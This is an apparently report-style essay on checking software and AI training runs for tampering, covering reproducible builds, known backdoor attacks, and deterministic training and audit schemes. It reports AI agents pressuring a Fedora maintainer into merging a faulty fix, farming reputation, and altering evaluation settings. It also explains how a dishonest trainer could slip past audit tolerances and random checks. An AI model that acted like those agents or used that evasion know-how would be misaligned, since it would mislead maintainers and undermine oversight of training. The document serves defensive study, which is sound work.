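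An agent can also wear a maintainer down by itself. In May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote on its development mailing list that an AI system seemed to be acting through an established contributor's account. It had assigned itself dozens of bugs, closed others without good reason, and proposed an incorrect fix to Fedora's installer. It answered objections to the fix with generated arguments that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

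The account's owner said someone had stolen his credentials. Williamson could not tell whether this was true, whether the owner had been running the agent, or whether an attacker still controlled the owner's email. Williamson found nothing that looked malicious. Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* reports that the installer changes were reverted. One of the installer's developers wrote that the agent had first looked like an eager newcomer, and that an automated version of the xz attack might look very similar.

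Maintainers normally judge contributors partly by their past work. A long record of good work is hard for a person to fake, because the person has to do the work. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) lists code review and community management among the tasks that Jia Tan took on while gaining trust. An agent can do such work for many projects at once, so its operator can build a good record with much less effort. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) describes an agent called Kai Gritun that emailed the maintainer of PouchDB, a JavaScript database, offering to contribute and citing at least six changes that another project had accepted. The security company Socket called this "reputation farming" and warned that it could prepare the way for attacks, though the warning does not show that Kai Gritun's operator planned one.

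An agent's record also belongs to an account, and the operator can change the model or its instructions behind that account overnight. A lab can test its own agents more thoroughly than it can test an employee, by running the same version of a model through a task thousands of times before giving it access. But good results would not rule out a backdoor that the tests never triggered.

Reputation restrains people partly because they have something to lose. An AI agent has no career to protect, so any penalty has to fall on the person or company that runs it. An agent's identity therefore matters mainly for finding out who is responsible, which model is running and what it can access. In a survey by CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, maintainers were willing to accept AI-generated code but wanted contributors to disclose it. Disclosure helps with honest contributors,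 but an attacker can leave it out.

Two-person approval also changes when agents write the code, because if an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, only one person has checked it. A second copy of the same model may not help as a reviewer, because both copies could share a flaw or a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government staff use models from different developers to check each other's work, and labs could do something similar.

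Limits on access are easier to carry over from people to agents because they do not require anyone to judge character. An agent without permission to start a training job should be unable to start one, however good its record. But the limits have to hold against a capable agent. OpenAI reported that agents changed evaluation settings on its research computers in July 2026. Anthropic reported that one of its models uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test. The OpenAI case is closer to tampering with training because labs use evaluations to decide which checkpoints to keep.

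## Measurements of reproducible builds in ordinary software

Access limits and approval rules failed at LiteLLM, and the company's own pipeline then built and signed the malicious release. Reproducible builds let outsiders check a release without relying on the publisher's staff or machines. Anyone who repeats a reproducible build with the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same bits, and can compare them with the file the publisher released.

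Reproducible builds are much older than the SolarWinds attack. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, trace the idea to the company Cygnus, which made its versions of some common programming tools reproducible in the 1990s. Bitcoin's developers adopted it in 2011 so that users could check that nobody had altered the program to steal their money. The Tor Browser, which protects its users' privacy, followed in 2013, and Debian's developers began organised work on it the same year.

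### How a rebuild exposes a tampered build server

Suppose the developers of a calculator program publish version 2.0 along with its source code, its build instructions and a list of the exact tools they used. Unknown to them, their build server has an implant like SUNSPOT. The hash of the published file begins with 9f3a. A university and a company with no connection to the developers each build version 2.0 from the public source, and both get a file whose hash begins with 41c7.

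The two rebuilders agree, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. Either the developers' server did something different, or the instructions are incomplete. The rebuilders can find out by comparing the files with diffoscope, a tool that converts files into readable text and lists the differences. If the files differ only in a recorded compiler version, the developers can correct their instructions. If the published file has a function that opens a network connection, and the source has no such function, someone probably tampered with the build or with the finished file.

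If all three hashes had differed, the build would not have been reproducible, and comparing them would have revealed little about tampering. If all three had matched, an attacker could have tampered with the builds only by making the same change to all three, or to something they shared, such as the source code or compiler.

### Why honest builds differ

Changing a single date in a file changes its hash, just as a backdoor would, so developers have to remove every harmless difference before a mismatch is useful evidence of tampering. Drexel and colleagues examined a list of 422 documented problems in Debian's packages as of November 2023. Timestamps accounted for 30% of them, randomness (including files packed in a random order) for 17%, and paths for 16%.

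| Cause | What happens | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current time into the file | Use a fixed date, such as the date of the release |
| File order | A tool packs files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the files first |
| Paths | A compiler records the folder where it ran | Record the path relative to the project's folder |
| Random values | A tool generates a new identifier for each build | Generate it from a fixed starting number |
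| Tool versions | Another version of the compiler produces different instructions | Record the exact version and install it again |

Many tools now read the date from a shared setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH instead of the computer's clock. But developers have to find the remaining uses of the clock one at a time. Drexel and colleagues traced one to fwupd, a program that updates the built-in software of Linux devices. Its build script wrote the time into the header of a compressed file. They sent the project a correction, which fixed the problem for every distribution that uses the new version.

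They also found an error in Arch Linux's packaging of Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites. The packaging script used an old version number to choose a dependency and then updated the number, so the finished package required a different version of the dependency from the one used to build it. This affected 16 packages. The error was accidental, but nobody had noticed it before the rebuilds failed.

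Rebuilders can also remove harmless differences from both files before comparing them, which helps with old releases that nobody can now change. Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025) tried this on 12,283 Java files that had not matched, in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*. Google's OSS-Rebuild made 9.48% of them match, and their extended version of it made 26.89% match. The researchers warn that a tool that removes too much could hide a real change.

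### How often builds match

The percentages below come from tests with different designs, so they do not form a fair ranking.

| Software | Date | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 packages | November 2023 | 95.2% |
| Arch Linux packages | November 2023 | 75.8% |
| Nix packages | 2024 | Up to 93% |
| Android apps in the IzzyOnDroid collection | June 2026 | 66.7% |
| Popular Python releases without compiled parts | 2026 | 15.4% or 19.1% of completed rebuilds, depending on the tool |

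The Debian and Arch figures that Drexel and colleagues report come from tests by the Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates this work across distributions. The researchers' own verifier checks for new Arch packages every five minutes, rebuilds them and publishes the results. They needed two powerful virtual machines to clear the initial backlog, but a refurbished desktop computer was enough after that.

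Reproducible Builds (2026) gives the Nix and Android figures in its June report. Nix builds each package from an exact description of its inputs. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, whose study the report summarises, found much lower reproducibility rates in Nix's early years, so describing the inputs exactly was not enough to produce identical bits.

The June report gives no overall percentage for Debian, but it records that rebuilders could reproduce Debian's installer for the first time and that every package in a basic container image of Debian's unstable version was reproducible. In its May report, Reproducible Builds announced that Debian would ship reproducible packages in "forky", its next major release, and in later releases. This is a significant change of policy, because in 2023 none of the large distributions required packages to be reproducible.

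The 95.2% also comes from comparing two test builds with each other, and these can match even when neither matches the file that Debian distributes, which is the match users need. The newer service reproduce.debian.net addresses this by rebuilding packages from Debian's official collection, as Reproducible Builds explained in February 2026.

Python packages do much worse. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, took up to five recent releases of each of 2,447 popular packages, excluding those with compiled parts, for a total of 10,449 releases. They ran two automatic rebuilding tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS-Rebuild. Macaron built 68.0% of the releases and OSS-Rebuild 56.5%. Macaron failed most often because it could not find the source repository. Each tool produced an identical file for only about one release in ten.

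Most of the mismatches that Dietrich and White could explain were harmless. They wrote a tool that ignores differences such as line endings, comments and the name of the packaging program. Among rebuilds whose source code they had matched to the published package, the tool accepted 60.2% of Macaron's rebuilds and 78.9% of OSS-Rebuild's. The accepted rebuilds cover only 34% and 42% of the 10,449 releases, so an automatic check could not confirm most of them.

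OSS-Rebuild could not build LiteLLM version 1.83.13 because it did not support the project's packaging tool. Macaron could not build a test release of version 1.84.0 because it lacked the exact build tool that release required. Both versions came out between the two attacks on LiteLLM. An outsider who wanted to check the October release by rebuilding it might therefore have had to set up the build by hand.

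Neither tool rebuilds packages that contain compiled code for processors or graphics cards, so the Python results do not cover many of the packages that developers use to train models.

Sharma and colleagues studied October 2024 records from Reproducible Central, a project that rebuilds published Java software. They selected modules that each had at least one mismatch, and 12,283 of the 34,271 files in those modules, or 35.8%, did not match. Because of that selection, this is not the failure rate for Java in general. Some causes were hard to anticipate, such as one project storing the results of its own speed tests in the file it released.

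The Go programming language shows that developers can make builds reproducible when they control the whole process. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Andrew Ayer independently checked more than 2,600 builds of Go's own tools, and every one matched. Go programs that use C code lose this reproducibility because the C compiler on each machine affects the result.

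Python's low rate may be easier to improve than it looks. Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* (cited by Dietrich and White) that timestamps in package archives caused most of the mismatches on PyPI. Most matching packages used packaging tools that fix these details automatically. If other popular tools did the same by default, thousands of projects could become reproducible without their maintainers doing anything.

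### Who rebuilds, and who acts on a mismatch

A reproducible package protects users only if someone independent rebuilds it and someone acts when the result differs. Drexel and colleagues wrote that only a few rebuilding services existed, most of them run by the Reproducible Builds project. Rebuilding ordinary packages takes little computing time. Dietrich and White's experiment took about 24 days on one Apple computer, or roughly three minutes per release for both tools together.

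LiteLLM's malicious October release was on PyPI for less than two hours, so a rebuilder's warning the next day would have come too late for most victims. A demonstration tool for Debian called repro-threshold avoids this delay. It intercepts each download, requests signed confirmation from independent rebuilders that they got the same file, and blocks installation unless enough of them confirm it.

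The user chooses how many rebuilders must confirm a package. If two of three must confirm it, an attacker who tampers with the package must also control two rebuilders, and one broken rebuilder cannot block an honest update. Requiring all three makes an attack harder, but a single failure then blocks the update. The tool also requires every dependency to be reproducible, so one unreproducible library can block many programs.

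Requiring engineers to investigate every rebuild that differs from the published file would be unworkable for Python today. About four in five of the completed rebuilds that Dietrich and White studied differed. With that many mismatches to investigate, engineers would probably start ignoring them, including the few that mattered.

The maintainer of the Rust programming language in openSUSE, another Linux distribution, argued in the blog post *Reproducible Builds* (2024), written after the xz attack, that reproducible builds "have no impact on the security of a supply chain" and take a great deal of time and energy. This is fair for a package that nobody rebuilds, but it is too sweeping as a general claim, because rebuilding a package and comparing the results can catch an attack on a build server like the one at SolarWinds.

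### Rebuilding Orion

The attackers changed Orion only on the build server, so a build from the repository on an uninfected machine would have produced a clean copy. Comparing that copy with the release would have shown a difference in one library file. The comparison would also have flagged the attackers' test code of October 2019, about five months before SolarWinds shipped the first working backdoor, because even code that does nothing changes the compiled file.

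This assumes that honest builds of Orion matched each other, or that engineers could explain any differences. It also assumes access to the source code, which customers did not have. Sharma and colleagues write that some US government contracts require vendors to hand over source code so that agencies can build the software themselves, but they cite only a comment on an internet forum.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. To repeat the 2020 attack, an intruder would have to make the same change in all three environments, alter the source code, or interfere with the comparison. The separate credentials are essential because an intruder who stole one administrator password that opened all three environments could alter every build.

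Customers still have to trust SolarWinds's report of the result. They would have stronger assurance if one of the builders belonged to someone else. The developers of DevGuard, a security product, have partly done this by building it both on GitHub and on a server at a German government address and comparing the hashes.

### Which source to rebuild: the dispute over xz

Researchers disagree about whether reproducible builds would have stopped the xz backdoor. Sharma and colleagues say reproducible builds can prevent such attacks, because if the release tarball does not match one built from the source code, the user can be sure that somebody has tampered with it. A year earlier, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that a reproducible build does not help if it starts from a compromised tarball.

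The two groups assume different starting points for a rebuild. Only the xz tarball contained the script that activated the backdoor, so two rebuilders who both started from it would have produced the same backdoored library, and the matching hashes would have made it look safe. Lins and colleagues are right about that case, which was common. Of about 61 Debian packages that important internet servers depend on, they found that only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository. They could not identify the origin of the code in nine others.

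Sharma and colleagues are right that comparing the altered xz tarball with the repository would have exposed the tampering. But legitimate tarballs often differ from their repositories too, so a mismatch does not prove tampering, and a check that rejected every mismatch would reject many safe releases.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building xz once from the tarball and once from the repository, then comparing the resulting libraries. They should be identical, because xz is reproducible and the extra files in an untampered tarball should not affect the result. With version 5.6.0 they would have differed, but only when building a Debian or RPM package, since the attacker's script did nothing in other builds.

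NixOS, the Linux distribution based on Nix, used the tarball because it has to build xz very early, before the tool that generates xz's missing helper files is available. NixOS needs xz to unpack other software, and the tool itself depends on xz. Malka therefore suggests building xz from the tarball as before, then rebuilding it from the repository once the other tools exist. Another approach is to make the tarball itself reproducible, as the database project PostgreSQL has done, so that anyone can generate it from the repository and compare hashes.

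All these checks rely on a clean repository. If Jia Tan had put the activating script there, every rebuild would have contained the backdoor and every hash would have matched.

Rebuilders can also choose the wrong source by accident. Dietrich and Hassanshahi (2026), in *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds*, studied Java packages that Google and Oracle build independently. They examined 85 releases whose source code did not match the original publisher's and found that the main cause was build tools that generate extra code.

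A provenance attestation does not always identify the exact source code behind a release. To rebuild version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun, Macaron used the commit named in the attestation. That commit had started the release process, but the project updated its version number just after it, so Macaron built version 1.5.1 instead.

### Looking for backdoors in the source

Reproducible builds can't detect malicious code in the source, so developers need another way to check for it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that examines each new change or release. Lily runs the new version of a program for ten minutes on automatically generated inputs and records the system calls that each input causes. System calls are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program.

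Lily raises an alarm when an input makes the new version produce a combination of system calls that it doesn't produce on its normal test inputs and that the old version doesn't produce on the same input. In one real case, someone had altered a file-transfer server called vsFTPd so that a username containing ":)" opened a remote command line. The release changed 1,407 lines of code, and Lily's report pointed to seven of them.

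The study tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, using three backdoors from real attacks and ten that researchers had made. Each test was repeated 20 times.

| What Lily examined | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single changes | 90% of runs | 0.2% of runs |
| Whole releases | 83% of runs | 4.3% of runs |

These false-alarm rates are low, but real backdoors are much rarer. A distribution that vetted 10,000 releases a year would get about 430 false alarms at the measured rate, and probably very few true ones. However, 40 of the 43 false alarms for releases came from two versions of one audio library, so the rate could be quite different for another set of programs. The reports are short, averaging at most a dozen lines per program, so a maintainer could read many of them.

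The researchers did not test Lily on xz, and it might well have failed there, because a generator of test inputs would almost never produce the signature that the xz backdoor required by chance. Kokkonis and colleagues recognise this problem but argue that projects monitor how much of their code the generated inputs reach, so a large unreached portion could attract attention. However, across the changes they measured, the inputs reached only about 32% of the affected lines on average, so unreached code is common.

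An attacker who knows about Lily could also corrupt the test inputs it uses as examples of normal behaviour. When the researchers added 100 backdoor-triggering inputs to this set, detection fell to 54% for single changes and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms to about 3% and 18%.

### A compiler that inserts the backdoor itself

Even a clean repository and several independent rebuilders may not rule out a backdoor. In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a compiler could plant a backdoor that appears in no source code. The compiler detects when it is compiling a sensitive program, such as the one that checks passwords, and adds a backdoor to it. It also detects when it is compiling its own source code, and adds both tricks to the new compiler.

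The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source. When anyone compiles the clean source with the altered compiler, the new compiler contains the tricks again, and reading the source does not reveal them. Rebuilders who all use this compiler get identical backdoored files, so their hashes match.

David Wheeler's remedy, published in 2005, uses a second, unrelated compiler. To check compiler A, a tester uses compiler B to compile A's source code, producing a new compiler, C. C should behave as A does, but its bits will differ because B translates code differently. The tester then uses C to compile A's source again. If A has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the result should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's trick, the result will not match unless B contains the same trick. Wheeler called this method diverse double-compiling and showed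 that it could expose a compiler he had deliberately corrupted.

In July 2026, *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) showed that the attack does not need a compiler. The demonstration used strip, a small tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs, which NixOS runs on almost everything it builds. Like other distributions, NixOS starts from a "seed" of ready-made programs, about twenty in this case, because building a compiler requires a compiler.

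The researchers altered only the copy of strip in that seed. When NixOS built a new copy of strip from clean source, the altered copy processed it and inserted the hidden code. The new copy did the same to the next one, and this continued through to the finished system. Each infected copy also inserted the code into the other programs it processed. The researchers then built a complete graphical installer for NixOS and started 3,791 of its programs. All except Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip, printed a harmless message showing that they contained the hidden code.

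No build failed and all of NixOS's own tests passed, partly because the hidden code stayed silent whenever it detected that it was running during a build. The researchers made their version easy to spot, but a real attacker could leave almost every program alone and infect only later copies of strip until one of them reached the intended target, perhaps years later.

Ordinary rebuilding would not detect this attack, because every rebuilder who starts from the same seed gets the same infected files. Double-compiling would not detect it either, because the tester changes the compiler but uses the same altered strip in both builds, so the results still match. Using an unrelated copy of strip in one of the builds should expose the difference, but the tester would have to do this for every tool that can modify finished programs. The researchers found that patchelf, which adjusts where a program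 looks for its libraries, could also carry the attack.

A more thorough remedy is to shrink the seed until a person can examine all of it. Developers of Guix, a distribution similar to NixOS, have reduced its seed to 357 bytes. Those bytes are used to build a very simple tool for writing machine code, which builds a slightly better one, and so on up to a modern C compiler. Everything after the seed is built from source code that people can read, so an attacker has no ready-made copy of strip to alter.

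Someone still has to read that source code, and the method relies on the processor and operating system on which the first steps run. Adopting it also takes a lot of work. Malka wrote in March 2025 that developers were adapting the 357-byte seed for NixOS, but the version of NixOS in the 2026 demonstration still started from its twenty or so ready-made programs.

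## Experiments on repeating a training run

Rebuilding a program exposes tampering only if honest rebuilds match. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that honest repeats of a training run do not match. They write that if an auditor repeats a suspicious run on clean machines and gets different weights, the "hash mismatch proves nothing". They attribute this to how graphics processors schedule work, how numbers are rounded, and how training frameworks choose between versions of the same operation. In 2026, however, two teams repeated training steps bit for bit on different makes of chip. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but engineers have to design a run for it from the start.

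### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers with limited precision. A common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 the numbers it can hold are 8 apart, so it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor splits each sum into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and combines the partial results. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the order of addition can change. Some programs add whichever piece finishes first, so the order depends on timing. Frameworks also test several programs for the same operation, which may add in different orders, and pick the fastest. Dividing a model among four processors instead of two changes where the sums are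 split.

Using another make of chip introduces further differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that hardware calculating a × b + c can round once, at the end, or twice, after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's graphics processors replace the numbers closest to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different platforms.

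### How small differences grow

A single rounding difference changes a weight very slightly. The next training step uses that weight to calculate its adjustments, so other weights change slightly too, and the step after that starts from all of these changed weights.

Rhyner and colleagues measured this by training a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps, using 4-bit numbers and ordinary rounding. They changed the number or arrangement of graphics processors every 40 steps. For the first 40 steps, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was identical to that of an uninterrupted run on one processor. The losses began to differ at step 41, just after the first change, and the gap later reached 4.2%. Another run that stopped and restarted at the same points but stayed on one processor matched the uninterrupted run throughout, so changing the processors had caused the difference,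 not restarting.

The gap between chips from different makers was larger. With the makers' own software, the losses on AMD and NVIDIA processors differed from the first step, typically by 0.75% on educational web text and at one point by 13.34%. Results also vary more with 4-bit numbers. When the team divided a model among four processors instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed with 4-bit numbers as with a common 16-bit format.

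These differences can affect behaviour. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such small effects produce meaningfully different models, and a retrained model gets some examples wrong that the earlier model got right. An auditor who repeated an ordinary run and found different weights could not tell from the hash whether someone had planted a backdoor, so Cesarano and Monperrus are right about ordinary runs.

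### Runs that repeat exactly

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a language model called OPEN-1B so that outsiders could check every step. The model has 1.61 billion weights, and training it on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every chip and rounds them by the same rules. Because Apple's processors turn the tiniest numbers into zero, the software makes all the other chips do the same. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so dividing the work differently doesn't change the number.

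The team also fixed the order of the training text before dividing it among the processors. Adding processors changes which one loads a passage, but each step still uses the same passages.

An auditor can repeat any of the 80,957 steps on a single machine. The audit program does the work of the 48 processors one after another, combines their results in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and checks the result against the published record. It runs on NVIDIA graphics processors, Apple computers and ordinary processors. The team also repeated some steps during training, because engineering problems divided the run into seven segments and each restart began from a point before the interruption. The team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones.

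The run also skipped ten steps, in two groups of five, because the calculated adjustments were abnormally large. A fixed rule triggered both skips, so an auditor can apply the same rule. If an engineer had added new data halfway through without recording it, the run would have been impossible to repeat.

All this slowed training. Standard PyTorch ran 5.2 to 6.8 times as fast on the same hardware, even with OPEN-1B's step-by-step hashing turned off. Partly because of the slowdown, the team trained its model on a tenth as much text as the developers of OLMo 2 1B used. OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, does better on most standard tests.

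Rhyner and colleagues found a faster method that does not fix the order. If a computer keeps enough digits, both sums in the 100,000,000 example give 1. Their system, CertiSum, trains with 4-bit numbers, whose products are simple enough that the usual 24 binary digits often suffice. On educational web text, they sufficed for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results. CertiSum tests whether a result is certain to be exact, and recalculates it with more digits if not. For some operations, where the test would rarely succeed, it skips the test and does the exact calculation.

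With CertiSum, the 8-billion-weight model had identical losses on AMD and NVIDIA processors at all 200 steps, and identical final weights. The results also stayed the same when the team rearranged the processors during training. But the comparison between chip makers used only 4,096 tokens per step, fewer than a million in total, and never more than four processors at once. OPEN-1B is better evidence that results can stay identical through a complete training run.

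| System | Training run | Hardware | Slowdown | Same bits on other makes of chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion weights, 400 billion tokens | 48 NVIDIA H100s | 5.2 to 6.8 times | Yes, on NVIDIA, Apple and ordinary processors |
| CertiSum | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | Up to four AMD MI350Xs or NVIDIA GB200s | 11.8% to 60.5% on larger inputs, up to 77.3% on smaller ones | Yes, on AMD and NVIDIA |

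Repeating a training run exactly adds much less running time if the repeat uses the same hardware in the same arrangement. Rhyner and colleagues report that a deterministic version of NVIDIA's training software, Megatron Core, adds only 2% to the running time, but is not guaranteed to produce the same bits after a change of layout or chip maker. An earlier system, EasyScale, added less than 1% on one type of graphics processor and 236% when it had to match results across types. PyTorch's own deterministic mode covers only repeats on the same release and platform.

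### Why companies already want exact repeats

AI companies have adopted deterministic training mainly because it helps them find mistakes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues explain in *OpGuard* that a bug or a faulty chip can corrupt a run long before it causes visible trouble. Their method, developed with researchers at ByteDance, compares two runs bit for bit to find where they diverge. If ordinary rounding also made the runs diverge, the mistake would be hard to pick out.

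Deterministic training has been used for very large models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training system for DeepSeek-V4 deterministic from end to end. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. It also reports that determinism can reduce the throughput of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made the slowest part of that calculation up to 1.28 times as fast.

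Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the initial training to improve reasoning and other skills, is harder to repeat. One program generates the model's answers and another learns from them, and the two often add numbers in different orders. A change in one generated word may change the rest of the answer and everything the model learns from it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab, working with the slime project, has made this kind of training fully reproducible. It concludes that repeating large models exactly is a "*tractable engineering problem*", though much of its evidence comes from running models, not training them.

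Repeating the run internally on identical hardware would be enough to catch many attackers who had altered one cluster. A lab that already trains deterministically for debugging could add this check without slowing its original run any further, though it would still have to pay for the repeat.

### What a mismatch can prove

If engineers have built a training run to repeat exactly, a mismatch between two runs proves that their data, software or settings differed, or that one of the machines made an error. A developer with a reproducible software build can draw the same conclusion from a mismatch, and the next task in both cases is to find the cause.

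Investigators can use hashes to quickly find the step where a repeated training run diverges from the original. Suppose the two runs agree at the start but disagree after OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps. An investigator compares their hashes at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the problem lies in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first. Halving the remaining steps this way at most 17 times isolates a single step where the runs diverge. Several people can then recalculate that step on different machines and see which run's result they get.

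Verde, a 2025 protocol that several of the same Gensyn researchers helped develop, uses disagreements in this way. Under its method, called refereed delegation, more than one party does the same computation and a referee settles any dispute. Rhyner and colleagues point out two limits. Verde fixes the order of sums on different hardware, but it works only if all chips round alike, which they do not with low-precision numbers. It also does not cover sums that several graphics processors calculate together, which OPEN-1B's software does.

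*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) gives the auditor a way to match the original hardware's results. The trainer calculates with more precision than necessary, rounds the results, and records the direction of rounding wherever another chip might round the other way. For example, the trainer's chip might get 0.4999 and the auditor's 0.5001. Rounded to whole numbers, these become 0 and 1, but if the trainer has recorded "down", the auditor also rounds down and gets 0. This keeps small errors from building up, so the auditor can compare hashes of the weights at regular intervals.

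An auditor using such a record should accept a correction only when the auditor's own number is very close to the dividing line. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could use the record to change results that were never in doubt.

Repeating a training run exactly can miss two kinds of tampering, both familiar to software developers from the xz backdoor and Thompson's compiler. First, it reproduces anything harmful in the declared data or code, as rebuilding xz from its tarball reproduced the backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit only makes certain which data a model learned from and does not remove its biases. Second, all of OPEN-1B's auditors use Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, so malicious code hidden there could give every auditor the same altered weights. Running the library on Apple instead of NVIDIA chips would avoid a compromised NVIDIA driver but not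 a compromised library. Auditors could check for malicious code in the library by repeating the run with a second one, written independently to the same rounding rules, as Wheeler used a second compiler to check the first.

### Checking parts of a run

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a check that repeats only part of the training run. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records the data used between them. A verifier loads some of these checkpoints, repeats the training up to the next one, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the trainer's. The verifier has to allow some difference because hardware may not reproduce a computation exactly, even when the trainer is honest.

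The scheme mainly targets people who claim to have trained a model without doing the work. It defines cheating as producing a proof with less computation than honest training would need. Researchers have since found ways to do this, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reviews some of them. An intruder in a lab's cluster has a different aim. The lab pays for the whole run, so the intruder can leave nearly all of it intact and alter one small part.

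*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of the idea. The trainer publishes a full description of the planned run, then commits to hashes of its checkpoints during training. Afterwards, a verifier picks ten 50-step segments at random and repeats them. The verifier also trains a reference model and uses it to judge whether the statistics the trainer reported from each step look genuine.

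The team trained three kinds of small neural network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They simulated three attacks, in which the attacker reversed some of the adjustments to the weights, corrupted some of the training labels, or stopped training early and made up the rest of the record. SciCheck rejected every run with reversed adjustments or corrupted labels. It also rejected 4.4% of the honest runs for one kind of network and none for the other two.

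SciCheck did worse on the invented records. When the attacker had made up 10% of the run, it accepted between 31% and 47% of the records, depending on the kind of network. At 30%, it accepted 2% to 4%, and at 50% it accepted none.

Nearly all of the successful detection came from repeating segments. The attackers had filled the gaps with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics, and the statistical tests were barely better than guessing at telling these from honest records. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that auditors could check whether a repeated run is statistically consistent with the original, without requiring the two to match bit for bit. SciCheck's results suggest that this check may be unreliable when the trainer supplies the statistics.

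SciCheck detected corrupted labels because the verifier repeated each segment with the clean data named in the published plan. If the attacker had corrupted that data before the plan was published, the verifier would have used the same bad labels and got a match.

### What a tolerance lets through

SciCheck measures the distance between the trainer's weights and the verifier's at the end of a segment, then divides it by how far the weights moved during the segment. An invented segment scored 1 in these tests because the attacker's weights did not move. The verifier sets the limit on this score by repeating parts of its own honest run. For one kind of network, which classified pictures of cats and dogs, honest repeats varied so much that the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84.

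One dishonest record passed because of this. The verifier happened to choose the segment in which the attacker had stopped training after 35 of its 50 steps. The segment scored 0.58, under that verifier's limit of 0.65.

An attacker could deliberately stay under the limit, so that every segment passed. Under a limit of 0.05, the attacker could shift the weights at the end of each segment by almost 5% of the distance they had moved during that segment. The verifier starts each segment from the trainer's own checkpoint, so earlier shifts do not count against the attacker. Unlike rounding errors, which push the weights in more or less arbitrary directions, these shifts can be in a direction the attacker chooses. Over 1,000 segments they could add up to almost as much movement as 50 whole segments of training, though later training might undo some of it.

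With exact arithmetic, the verifier can set the limit at zero, which closes this opening and removes the need for a reference run to decide what counts as close enough. SciCheck's whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

### How many segments to check

Sampling can still miss an attack when every comparison is exact. Take a run with 1,000 segments, of which an auditor repeats 50 at random. If the attacker altered one segment, the chance that the auditor picks it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. If the attacker altered ten, the auditor misses all of them with a probability of

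(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 0.60,

so the chance of catching at least one is about 40%.

| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching at least one with 50 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |

Random checks are good at catching someone who skips much of the training but poor at catching a single act of sabotage. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching one altered segment at 1.5% to 12% in their tests.

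SUNSPOT had to alter every Orion build that would carry the backdoor, so a careful rebuild of any one of those releases could have exposed it. An implant on a training cluster might act during only one segment and then delete itself. The change would persist in the weights, but each later step would be calculated correctly from its starting checkpoint. If the run had 1,000 segments, an auditor who repeated any of the other 999 would get a perfect match.

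An attacker might prefer to tamper near the end of training, because later training could weaken an earlier change. An auditor could therefore always repeat the final segments and those next to a restart, and pick other segments to repeat at random. This would help against an attacker who did not know the plan.

The auditor must also keep the choice of segments secret until the trainer has committed to the whole run. In SciCheck's design, the trainer learns some of the choices after each pass through the data. Once the trainer knows all ten, it can do anything in the remaining segments without risk of being caught. The design also doesn't ensure that the segments come from the model the trainer finally submits. Nguyen and colleagues say a verifier could close this gap by checking that each segment's final hash matches the next segment's starting hash, and that the last hash belongs to the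 submitted model.

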